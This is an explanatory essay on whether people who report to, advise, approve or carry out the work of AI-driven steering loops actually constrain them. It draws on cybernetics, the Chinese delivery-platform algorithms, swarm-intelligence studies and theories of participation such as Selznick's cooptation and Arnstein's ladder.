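# Do people inside an AI steering loop constrain it?

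## What a steering loop is and where people can sit in it

In a steering loop, a system repeatedly measures the state of the world, compares it with a target, which is the state it works to reach or hold, decides what to do, and acts. Mueller recounts in *Control* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who helped found the study of such loops, named the field cybernetics after the art of the steersman.

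AI systems now run loops of this kind with many people inside them, who report to the system, advise it, approve its proposals or carry out its instructions. The loop may be unable to run without these people, but they constrain it only if it would have gone in a different direction had they wanted it to. Whether they do depends a good deal on where in the loop they sit.

### From a thermostat to a delivery fleet

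A household thermostat has all the parts of a steering loop. Someone turns the dial to 20°C, which sets the target. A thermometer measures the room (sensing), the device compares the reading with the dial and switches the heater on if the room is too cold (deciding), and the heater warms the air (acting). Then the thermometer takes another reading. Because the loop measures the results of its own actions, it can cope with events that nobody predicted. If a guest opens a window, the temperature drops, the heater runs for longer, and the room returns to 20°C. The guest changes how long the heater runs, but only the person at the dial changes the temperature the room settles at, unless the weather is too cold for the heater to keep up.

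Suppose a company uses an AI system to coordinate 1,000 people who run a city's deliveries. The board has set a target of delivering every order within 40 minutes at the lowest possible cost. The system collects locations from the riders' phones, estimates how long each trip will take, assigns orders and routes, and records when the orders arrive. It uses those arrival times to correct its next assignments and, over weeks, its estimates. About 900 of the people are riders. The rest run the stations, plan changes to zones and routes, or approve the changes the system proposes.

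| Place in the loop | Who sits there in the delivery example | What that person can affect directly |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | A board member who votes for the 40-minute limit | What counts as success for everybody else |
| Reporting | A rider who taps "arrived at restaurant", or a supervisor who reports a flooded road | What the system has to go on |
| Proposing | A planner who suggests a new pick-up point | Which options come up for decision |
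| Approving | A supervisor who accepts or rejects the week's changes | Whether a given option goes ahead |
| Carrying out | A rider who collects the food and delivers it | How, and how well, an instruction turns into a delivery |

Reporting is part of sensing, proposing and approving are parts of deciding, and carrying out is part of acting. The phrase "human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's operation, so it fits every row of the table and gives little indication of how much power the person has. In *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Saxton (2026) distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand, one who supervises and can abort, one who shaped the data and the model before the system went live, and one who has no time to step in. For each case Saxton, who writes mainly about weapons, asks who has the authority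 to decide, whether there is time to intervene and whether an override exists.

The time condition also matters in the delivery example. If each of the 900 riders carries 30 orders over a 12-hour day, the system makes more than 37 assignments a minute, too many for a supervisor to weigh one by one. A supervisor could only approve the rules that produce them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against carelessly placing a human in a loop and set out the many roles that person might have to play. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that a law that overlooks this can make a scapegoat of the person at the approval desk.

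### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, so a person whose goal is for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. The paper calls whatever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system. A thermostat is only a system, because a person sets its target temperature.

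On their account an entity in control needs four things:

1. It must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop serving their purpose.
2. Its system must have a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
3. The system must have requisite variety, which is the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it meets.
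4. The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals above them.

For the delivery company, this means that the board can change 40 minutes to 45 if it has to, the phones and assignment software work, there are enough riders for a wet Friday evening, and the riders try to deliver on time. Chin and colleagues use their own example of a delivery company, one with trucks, to explain how a firm gets its workers to try. Drivers have their own goals, and the company cannot directly control what they do. Instead, it sets constraints and incentives, such as a bonus for reaching a delivery target, so that drivers' own choices also serve the company. If a driver wants to learn the guitar, that does not matter to the company as long as the driver practices after work.

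Chin and colleagues also write the definition as a function, where *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if goal *g* is plausible and system *s* can reliably reach it. An entity controls a goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some system *s* available to it. It can therefore control one goal and not another. For example, a rider may have full control over how to get a meal up to the fourteenth floor but none over the minutes allowed for it. This is why they insist that any statement about control must specify who has it and at what level.

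Three of their four requirements concern reaching a goal, and the fourth concerns setting it. People inside a loop can supply much of what those three require by observing, acting and solving problems, even when the goal is set elsewhere.

The centre of a loop is whoever can set its target and change its rules. In the delivery example, that is the board. It could also be a single owner, a ministry or an AI system, since Chin and colleagues treat an AI as an entity once it shows enough goal-directed behaviour. If the board let the software choose its own time limits and could no longer take that power back, the software would be the centre. If the software shortens the limits by itself but the board can restore them at any time, the board is still the centre.

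Central control is less controversial in a company than in a city. Mueller points out that an organization is supposed to have one well-specified objective, whereas a society contains many people and organizations with different purposes. Mueller also notes that Wiener himself protested against hierarchies in which "all orders come from above, and none return".

### Essential to the loop, with no say over the target

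Food delivery in China is a real example. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of the platforms Meituan and Ele.me, which Chuang (2020) translated as *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. Meituan's dispatch software could assign 10,000 orders to 10,000 riders in a second. It relied on the riders for information as well as to make the deliveries. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports that the platforms required riders to keep GPS tracking on and to report each step from the restaurant to the customer.

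Those reports worked against the riders who made them. Riders sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic to meet a time limit. They wanted more time, but the software received a measurement of how fast they could go. According to Caixin, the system adapted to the new data and the riders then faced a shorter limit. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Those figures are one man's recollection, but the average delivery time across the industry also fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

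A more skilled job did not necessarily bring more say. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who interviewed both riders and developers, told Renwu that programmers implemented rules that the platform made. Station managers could override the software. At one station, it stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12, but the manager could assign more by hand, and in bad weather a rider might carry as many as 26. After 2018 the same manager could no longer ask Meituan to limit incoming orders, so he could overrule the software only in the direction of its existing target.

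### The test of constraint

Let *C*(*w*) be the course a steering loop takes when the people inside it want *w*, with everything else held fixed. They constrain the loop if some other set of wants, *w′*, would have produced a different course, so that *C*(*w′*) ≠ *C*(*w*). If *C* is the same whatever they want, they don't constrain the loop, even if they formally sign off on its decisions.

Under this test, agreement doesn't show whether the people inside constrain the loop. If all 1,000 people in the delivery company vote for the 40-minute limit, the record looks the same whether their vote could have stopped the limit or the board would have imposed it anyway. The test is informative only when the people inside wanted something different from what the centre wanted, and even then somebody has to judge what would otherwise have happened.

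People who fail the test individually may pass it as a group, because a feedback loop can compensate for small disturbances more easily than large ones. If one rider slows to a safer pace and delivers 24 orders a day instead of 30, the system spreads the other six among 899 colleagues, and the city's delivery times don't change. Many riders told Renwu that somebody else would always take the order. If all 900 slow down together, 5,400 orders a day have no rider, and the company has to hire, pay more or relax the limit.

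The Chinese history only partly fits this reading. Chuang cites a China Labor Bulletin count in which reported strikes by food delivery riders rose from 10 in 2017 to at least 45 in 2019. Delivery times kept shrinking until the Renwu article drew millions of readers. The next day, Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that in July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' deadlines. Meituan later said in an official filing that it displays the longest of four estimated delivery times.

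The riders' wishes had not changed, but journalists had now reported them to a public and a government with power over the companies, when that government already meant to rein in large technology firms. Police detained riders who tried to organize strikes themselves. We can't know what would have happened in 2020 without the article, but the sequence suggests that the riders' wishes affected the algorithm only once somebody more powerful than the platforms took them up.

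### Errors and targets, machines and owners

A person inside a loop may catch mistakes in the pursuit of the target, or may change the target. Argyris (1982), writing about learning in organizations, used a thermostat to explain the difference. A thermostat set to 68°F does what he called single-loop learning, because it corrects departures from the setting but leaves the setting alone. Double-loop learning begins when people question the objective itself. Argyris thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations was single-loop, and that quality controls and audits exist to serve it. A supervisor who stops the delivery software from sending a rider the wrong way down a street may save a life and makes the loop better at meeting its 40-minute limit, but doesn't change the limit.

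Recent agreements between Chinese platforms and the official trade union federation contain both sorts of change. The Ningbo news site 中国宁波网 reports in *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026) that 18 platforms covering more than 25 million workers had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms by November 10, 2026, after the federation held 68 consultation meetings. Several platforms added more human review to appeals against penalties, which corrects errors. Other terms change the rules themselves. Yicai Global's *China’s National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers* (2026) reports that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have abolished fines for late deliveries.

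It is less clear whether the workers' wishes produced these terms. *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026), an article in the Chinese legal newspaper 法治日报, lists time estimates and route planning among the five core subjects of negotiation. The workers' side had at least five representatives, but each platform's own union selected them, under the guidance of a local or industry union. A Meituan manager told 中国宁波网 that late fines had been fully abolished since the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 meetings cannot have caused that change, though earlier pressure may have.

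Constraining an AI system also differs from constraining its owners. The station manager who exceeded the 12-order cap overruled the software in the owner's interest. The 2021 regulators left the software to the engineers and constrained the companies, which then had to rewrite it. An owner may willingly pay people to restrain the system whenever it departs from the owner's wishes, so a loop can be well supervised even if its owner is not accountable to any of the people in it.

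People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what effect participation usually has. Some think it works as a check, because a loop that depends on what people know and do cannot go far in a direction they oppose. Others think it legitimizes central steering, since consultation and approval lead people to accept the centre's decisions as rightful even when nobody consulted could have changed them. Still others think only the power to refuse constrains the loop, and that reporting, advising or approving matters little unless people can withhold something the loop needs and cannot easily replace.

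## The case that people inside the loop keep it in check

A city can go wrong in more ways than any board or software can handle, so the centre of a steering loop has to leave some decisions about how to respond to people on the spot. Those who see participation as a check base their case on this dependence.

### Ashby's law

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, expressed the limit on the centre mathematically by treating regulation as a game played on a table whose rows are disturbances and whose columns are responses. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and chooses a response, and the cell where that row and column meet gives the outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome is the same every time.

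Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. A regulator who gets the desired outcome in the first row has to move to a new column to get it again in the second row, and to another in the third. Once the columns run out, the next row must give a different outcome. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

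Suppose that a delivery can go wrong in 100 distinct ways, from a flooded road to a locked stairwell, and that the dispatch software has 10 responses, such as changing the route or sending a second rider. Suppose also that each response leads to any given outcome, such as a hot meal on time, for at most one of the 100 problems. The software can then produce that outcome for at most 10 problems, and at least 90 end in something else. Across all 100 problems, there will be at least 100/10 = 10 different outcomes.

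If the riders also have 10 responses, such as phoning the customer or finding another entrance, and can combine any of them with any of the software's 10, the company has 10 × 10 = 100 joint responses. The minimum number of kinds of outcome drops to 100/100 = 1, so every meal can arrive hot and on time. The gain depends on combining responses, because if the riders could only act instead of the software, there would be 20 responses and at least 100/20 = 5 kinds of outcome. These figures are only minimums, and to get a single kind of outcome, every disturbance needs a pair of responses that fixes it, and the rider and the software have to find that pair.

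Under the law of requisite variety, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, with each measured as a logarithm: *V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>. In base 10, the software alone leaves a variety of 2 − 1 = 1, or 10 kinds of outcome, and the software with the riders leaves 2 − 2 = 0, or one kind. Stafford Beer later built his viable system model of organizations on this law.

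Ashby showed that a regulator can do no better than its channels of communication allow, and this limits a centre that tries to learn all 100 responses itself. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers, each sending 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours, bring the general 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million needed. The general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Ashby applied the same reasoning to Hitler, arguing that his power to regulate Germany would have been "just 1 man-power, and no more", but added that the future would have to test this. An AI centre has far wider channels than a general or a dictator, but it still needs somebody at the flooded road to report the water and find a way around it.

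The centre can also reduce its need for other people's responses by making disturbances matter less. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn warn that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, does not hold in general because it leaves out buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any active response. If an insulated bag keeps a meal hot through ten kinds of delay, those delays no longer need ten different responses. In Ashby's table, buffering lets an outcome appear more than once in a column. If every outcome can appear ten times in a column, the software's 10 responses could be enough for all 100 disturbances.

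The law concerns capacity and doesn't account for what anyone wants, so its supporters need discretion to explain how capacity becomes a check. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it could do) from its effective variety (what it will do in operation). Riders who know ten ways to save a late order add only one to the effective variety if the app permits only one. To get the other nine, the company has to let riders choose, which also lets them choose badly on purpose. If enough of them come to oppose the target, the outcomes spread back towards 10 kinds. The loop's course then depends on what the riders want, as the test of constraint requires.

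### Feedback from people

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made a broader argument of this kind at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center on November 19, 2025. The talk's abstract, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as existing superintelligences. Weyl sees AI as a way to extend such systems. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that digital systems separated from people are dangerous because "they don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the ability to keep vital conditions steady. He also thinks they are less useful because they aren't part of how people produce things.

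*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical reason to expect trouble from that separation. Developers usually train an AI system as if the world will stay the same whatever the system does. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to it. Formally, the probability *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* now depends on the system's policy π, so *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′*|*s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s′*|*s*, *a*). The harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to behave differently, and the sooner the pattern disappears. Trivedi and colleagues add that people coordinate through an arrangement only while they accept it. Once they stop accepting it, they resist it, work around it or leave.

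This argument about how such systems should behave is supported by examples, some of them imagined. In one imagined example, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though the city's restaurants have empty tables. The adaptation changes the outcome, but to one nobody wanted. People can therefore disturb a loop without being able to steer it toward a better outcome.

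In another of their examples, junior radiologists learn from images that an AI system has annotated, while senior ones get out of practice. Both confirm the system's suggestions, and the system learns from their confirmations. People still report and approve, but their feedback loses value because less and less of it comes from their own judgment rather than from the system. Weyl's feedback can stabilize a loop only if the people giving it can still notice when the loop is wrong.

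Weyl's example is Kaizen, a system that Japan's factories introduced after the Second World War. Workers who received carefully chosen information about the wider production process were better able to improve their own step in it. No factory can teach every line worker everything about a car, so someone has to decide what to share. Weyl says "you have to take a bet" on which information matters most. If managers tell workers about defects but not about a plan to speed up the line, the workers may suggest excellent ways to reduce defects but say nothing about the plan.

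Whether workers act together depends partly on what they know about one another. Weyl stresses common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but only a child's public laughter tells them that everybody else sees it too. Similarly, 900 riders may each think a time limit is dangerous and still keep to it, because each expects the others to. Weyl recommends tools such as Polis, used in Taiwan, which sorts people's opinions into clusters and shows where the clusters agree. Such a tool could help riders discover that they can act together.

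Participation could also simply make a decision more palatable. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social* covers the same lecture given in New York in December 2025. It lists among Weyl's research suggestions interfaces that make government by algorithm feel "participatory rather than imposed". Such interfaces could create that feeling whether or not the participants can change anything.

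### How a conversational swarm works

Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014, has tried to build a decision-making system out of people. Rosenberg (2016), in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence, a Human-in-the-Loop Approach to A.I*, presented a platform on which online users answered questions together in real time. They did so by pulling a shared puck across the screen towards the answers they preferred. That worked for choosing among fixed options but gave nobody a way to explain a view or suggest a new option, so the company moved on to conversation. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, describes the newer method, which goes roughly as follows:

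1. The software divides a large group into subgroups of four to seven people. In bigger groups everybody gets less time to speak, and beyond 10 or 12 people a discussion becomes a series of monologues.
2. Each subgroup gets an AI surrogate, which runs on a large language model. The surrogate follows the conversation, summarizes the main points and passes them to surrogates in other subgroups. Those surrogates then raise the points as if they were members of the conversation.
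3. People argue with what they hear. Points that persuade one subgroup are more likely to travel to another, so support gathers around some answers and drains away from others.
4. The software estimates from the chat how strongly people support each answer, and works out the group's answer from those estimates.

Rosenberg borrowed the idea from schools of fish, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours but a change of direction quickly reaches the whole school. A forceful or senior person can directly dominate only one subgroup. Their idea spreads further only if people who hear it from a surrogate find it persuasive.

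### What the swarm studies found

Unanimous AI ran the first of the two best-known tests itself. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) showed 241 people a photograph of a jar of gumballs and gave them ten possible answers to choose from. They answered once by survey and once in a swarm of 47 subgroups, with up to four minutes for each. The second, *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), gave groups of about 35 people a standard IQ test made up of visual patterns. Three of that study's four authors worked for Unanimous AI and the fourth was at Carnegie Mellon University.

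| Method | Error in the gumball study | Effective IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 55% | 100 |
| Individuals' answers combined statistically | 25% | 115 |
| Conversational swarm | 12% | 128 |

The jar held 659 gumballs, and the swarm's estimate was off by 82. The swarm made one estimate of one jar, so luck may explain part of its lead over the averaged surveys. The study's significance test compared the swarm with the average individual, which is easier to outperform than the survey average.

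The IQ result is based on more questions. Individuals answered 45.7% correctly, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points, and the researchers set their average IQ at 100. Swarms answered 80.5% correctly, which gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7)/18.6 = 128. The gap was wider on the harder half of the test, where swarms answered 70.1% correctly and individuals 29.5%. For the middle row of the table, the researchers drew individual answers at random, sorted them into simulated subgroups and took the most popular answer.

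Members of those simulated subgroups never talked to one another. The 13-point difference between 115 and 128 may therefore come from the surrogates, or from five people in a chat room explaining a pattern to one another. A trial with the same chat rooms but no surrogates would separate the two effects.

Rosenberg goes further. In a guest article for VentureBeat, he argued that connecting people into a superintelligent system would make human values and interests "inherent at every level", whereas companies that build values into an AI can't predict how long the alignment will last. He also expects managers to hand important decisions to AI agents once those agents seem cleverer than their staff, and he wants people to keep a role in such decisions. His argument is strong for a swarm whose surrogates add nothing of their own, because the answer changes when the participants want something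 different and say so.

We can't tell from the gumball and IQ studies whether this holds for values, because everyone in them wanted the same thing, a correct answer. In an earlier trial that came closer to testing values, eighty people discussed the Republican candidates for US president and settled on a favourite within six minutes, giving more than 200 reasons. Even so, a group can settle on a favourite while overlooking the concerns of a minority, and people who share a prejudice may amplify it.

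Newer versions include AI agents as well as people. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that searched the web and joined team discussions without being asked. Teams of four or five people forecast 34 baseball games, with the agent present in half the trials, where it wrote 18% of the messages. With the agent present, the teams' average error in predicting winners was 25% lower, but the agent had no reliable effect on predictions of total runs.

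The AI agent was supposed to supply facts and leave opinions to the team. In one discussion it gave encouraging figures about San Francisco's pitcher, and the team's preference for Boston weakened. The team still picked Boston, which won. But a well-timed fact can shift a group's judgement, and the agent now chooses some of the facts the team sees.

### Holding a target and choosing one

Ashby's law explains how a loop holds a target, and Ashby says explicitly that the target comes from elsewhere. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a controller *C* sets the target and a regulator *R* must obey. If *R* regulates perfectly, *C* has complete control over the outcome. The riders who add their 10 responses to the software's may therefore be giving the board more power, since it can now set any time limit and expect it to be met. The Chinese riders who sped to meet their shrinking limits did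 something similar by supplying responses that no dispatcher could have ordered.

The best reply is that Ashby assumed obedience, and people don't always obey. On Chin and colleagues' account, a company loses control when its workers' goals diverge too far from its own, so it has to choose targets that they will serve reasonably well. This protects workers best against targets they would work to defeat. If they merely dislike a target, a bonus may win them over, and if only a few oppose it, others can do the work instead. The check depends on people being willing to withhold their effort, and their knowledge matters because it makes that effort hard to replace. The check also weakens as the centre finds ways to buffer disturbances or automate responses.

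### Accuracy and authority

A group's answer can be accurate without anyone having to act on it. In the gumball study, the researchers chose the question and the ten possible answers, and nobody was bound by the group's estimate. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, asked two groups of about 75 people to think up new uses for surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers. In 147 survey responses, more than 80% said they felt more heard in the swarm than in an ordinary chat room, and felt more ownership of the resulting answers. A company could get the same survey results and still ignore the group's ideas.

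Defenders can answer that a board hurts its own results when it ignores good advice. If the riders' swarm predicts how many winter orders will be late more accurately than the board's analysts do, a board that overrules it will miss its own target more often. The software also stores every assertion with the reasons for and against it, so the board would be overruling a documented case. If the riders or the public can read that record, the board may have to explain its decision.

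This works well for questions about how to reach a target that everybody shares. It works less well when the riders think 40 minutes isn't worth the injuries, because a board that disagrees can accept their forecast of the injuries and still keep the limit. The board could promise in advance to adopt whatever limit the swarm chose, but then the promise would constrain it, even if the swarm were bad at estimating.

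### What travels between the groups

In the original swarm, people supply all the content, but software selects what each subgroup hears from the others. Rosenberg and colleagues' brainstorming study describes a matchmaking program that looks for subgroups with a new idea to pass on and for subgroups that haven't received one recently. It picks the idea most likely to challenge the receivers. The surrogates also adjust their wording to convey how strongly the original speakers felt. Software calculates the final result, which in the gumball study was a weighted average that participants couldn't see while they were talking.

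Whoever writes these rules could influence the answer without adding a word. If the program rarely passed on complaints about pay, each subgroup might conclude that only it cared about pay. Every complaint would still be in the database, but the subgroups would never gain the common knowledge that Weyl considers essential.

In the program's defence, any large discussion needs a filter, because 241 people can't all listen to one another in four minutes. A human chair also decides who speaks, and usually leaves no complete record of the points that weren't heard. With the swarm's database, an outside auditor could compare what people said with what the surrogates passed on, and rerun the question under a different matching rule. If the answer changed, the participants would know that the rule had affected it. This safeguard depends on who can open the database and change the rule. If only the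 company's board can, the participants have to trust the board to tell them if its own filter misrepresented them.

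## The case that their presence lends authority to the centre

A board may invite people to discuss a decision it has already made. Those who see participation as a way of legitimising decisions argue that the board still gains from this, partly because outsiders assume that somebody affected by the decision has agreed to it.

### What the Tennessee Valley Authority shared

The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region across seven southern states. David Lilienthal, its chairman for much of the 1940s, presented it as democracy at the grass roots. The agency promised to make its decisions in the valley instead of in Washington, and to work with local people through their existing institutions.

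In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick argued that the promise also protected the agency, through a process he called cooptation. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes his definition, in which an organization absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence". Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation.

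An organization uses formal cooptation when it needs the public to see its authority as legitimate, or needs a convenient way to reach the public. It sets up committees and gives people places on them. These members share the appearance of authority and some of the work that comes with it, while the organization keeps the decisions. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, farmers who tried out its new fertilizers joined county associations. Selznick found that these associations mostly helped to administer a programme that others had designed.

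In informal cooptation, an organization gives way to a group that could already harm it. According to a passage Betz reproduces, the TVA had adapted less to the people in general than to institutions with "the power to smooth or block its way". In farming, these were the state agricultural colleges, their advisory services and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the colleges and in return gained allies who defended it in Congress.

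Those allies changed the TVA's policy. At first the agency bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public recreation. Its agricultural staff, who sided with the colleges, wanted farmland to stay in private hands, and they got the agency to buy much less. The TVA also took the colleges' side against two other federal agencies, one of which existed to help poor farmers and tenants. So the farm lobby passes the test of constraint, because the TVA would probably have kept more of the shoreline public if the lobby had wanted that. Tenant farmers don't pass it, because they would have got much the same programme whatever they wanted.

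This makes it hard to say that participation only legitimizes. Some of the people inside the TVA's loop did steer it, but they could do so because they could already block the agency before anyone invited them in. The talk of grass roots then made a bargain with one interest look like the consent of the whole valley. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* similarly accuses Lilienthal of passing off the TVA's "self-serving compromises as visionary ideals".

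Selznick also noticed that organizations seldom advertise informal cooptation, because openly admitting they had given way would damage the authority they were trying to protect. Formal cooptation works only if people can see it. A delivery company might publish the minutes of a monthly riders' panel that has never changed anything, but grant longer preparation times after one phone call from a restaurant chain that supplies a third of its orders. Someone who read only the minutes would misjudge who influences the company.

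### Eight rungs

Before writing *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a 1960s programme to rebuild poor urban neighbourhoods. The paper defined participation as citizen power and arranged its degrees on a ladder. The right-hand column below applies those degrees to the riders.

| Rung | What citizens get | What the riders might get |
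|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme's policy and management | A cooperative that they run themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the seats, or a veto | Six of the eleven seats on the committee that sets time limits |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | A negotiated limit that the board cannot shorten by itself |
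| 5. Placation | The right to advise, while officials judge the advice | Two riders, picked by managers, on the committee |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give their opinions | A survey about time limits |
| 3. Informing | News of a decision, often with no way to reply | A message that announces the new limit |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their own supposed failings | A stress-management course for riders who complain |
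| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | A form endorsing a plan that nobody has explained to them |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three tokenism. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white spent an hour discussing six playgrounds for small children. Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white district and two in theirs. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs that most of the residents didn't understand, and the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer distribution. The objection hadn't changed the plan, and the city now had the residents' endorsement.

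In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished proposal to a mostly hostile crowd and called the meeting an example of participation in planning. To prove it, they asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer thought this was "a little like asking who favors motherhood". The officials had agenda control, the power to choose the options that others vote on, so the residents could vote on a clinic but not on whether to write the proposal themselves.

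The ladder ranks people by the power they hold, but another of Arnstein's cases shows that people on a low rung can still change an outcome. Planners in Denver assumed that residents paid too much at local shops because they needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the shopkeepers, though expensive, gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no power to make them do this, but information was enough because the planners wanted to help and were wrong about how.

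The political theorist Carole Pateman distinguished three kinds of participation in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), which mainly concerns workplaces. In pseudo-participation, managers let workers discuss a decision already made so that the workers will accept it. In partial participation, workers influence the decision but managers keep the final power to make it. In full participation, every member of the deciding body has equal power over the outcome. Denver's residents had partial participation. Partial participation can pass the test of constraint, but the workers' influence lasts only as long as the managers are willing to listen.

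Pateman also distinguished decisions about daily work from decisions about the whole enterprise. A team of riders might divide up its shifts by equal vote, which is full participation at the lower level. A company could truthfully call them self-managing even though they had no say over the 40-minute limit.

Pateman supported participation and thought that people learn to take part by taking part, but she objected to schemes that produced only the feeling of it. That feeling is hard to distinguish from actual participation using surveys. In *The Arnstein Gap*, Bailey and Grossardt (2025) return to a method they introduced in 2006, which uses Arnstein's ladder to measure directly how people perceive participation. This can reveal discontent that officials would rather ignore. But a skilful exercise in pseudo-participation might also score well, just as the people in Rosenberg's brainstorming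 swarm could feel heard whether or not anyone used their ideas.

### Why employers offer a say

If participation mostly helps the centre, it should appear when the centre needs help. Harvie Ramsay, a British industrial sociologist, argued in *Cycles of Control* (1977) that this had happened in Britain. Employers took up profit-sharing during labour unrest in the late nineteenth century, joint councils around the end of the First World War, production committees during the Second, and new forms of participation when unions were strong in the 1960s and 1970s. On Ramsay's account, employers offered workers a say when workers threatened their authority, and the schemes became trivial or died out once the threat had passed.

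The main objection is that British employers introduced more team briefings, quality circles and employee share schemes in the 1980s. Unions were losing members and unemployment was high, so employers had less to fear, and Ramsay's theory predicts that they would have lost interest in participation. Ackers, Marchington and colleagues (1992), in *The Use of Cycles?*, argued that managers also adopt such schemes to improve quality, respond to competitors or further their own careers. A defender of Ramsay could answer that briefings and quality circles gave workers much less than a seat on a council, as one would expect from employers who felt safe. That seems fair, but it changes the theory from one about when participation appears to one about how much of it employers concede.

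An employer's motive doesn't settle whether workers gained anything. A frightened employer may offer a committee with no power or a real concession, and the concession is more likely if the committee fails to calm people down. The recent agreements between Chinese delivery platforms and the official union federation came after years of strikes, bad publicity and regulation, as Ramsay would have expected, but some of their terms still changed the rules under which riders work.

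### Control without a headquarters

The critics so far have described a centre with a physical location. A network without one may not solve the problem, even though it would seem to leave nobody for the participants to legitimize. Two writers, one building on the other, explained why control can survive the loss of a headquarters.

In his 1990 essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that a looser kind of control was replacing the discipline Michel Foucault had described, which worked inside enclosed places such as schools, factories and prisons. Under this looser control, people move about freely while institutions continuously adjust what each of them may do. Deleuze borrowed an example from Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where everybody opens the barriers to their street or district with an electronic card that might fail on a certain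 day or between certain hours. Deleuze thought the barrier mattered less than the computer that tracks each person's position and decides whether to let them through.

Alexander Galloway, an American media theorist, applied this idea to the internet in *Protocol* (2004). No headquarters approves each message on the internet, and a message can take many routes, but every connected machine must follow the same protocols, which are technical rules for exchanging data. Galloway argued that control lies in those rules. He compared them to speed bumps, which make drivers want to slow down, whereas a police officer forces them to. He also pointed out that parts of the internet are strictly hierarchical, including the system that turns names into numerical addresses.

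Suppose the delivery company closes its dispatch centre and lets the riders' 900 phones share out the orders. When an order comes in, nearby phones offer a delivery time and the best offer wins. No manager or central program assigns orders. But to join the network, a phone must share its location, never offer a time over 40 minutes, and pass on a record of its late deliveries, which the other phones use to rank its future offers.

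Thirty riders decide that the 40-minute limit is dangerous and start to offer 50. The other phones discard these offers as errors. The remaining 870 riders take the orders, about one extra each per day, and the thirty earn nothing until they go back to 40. The board then publishes a new version of the rules with a limit of 35 minutes, and phones without it can't connect. Nobody has given any rider an order, but the board is still the centre, and every rider now works to its shorter limit.

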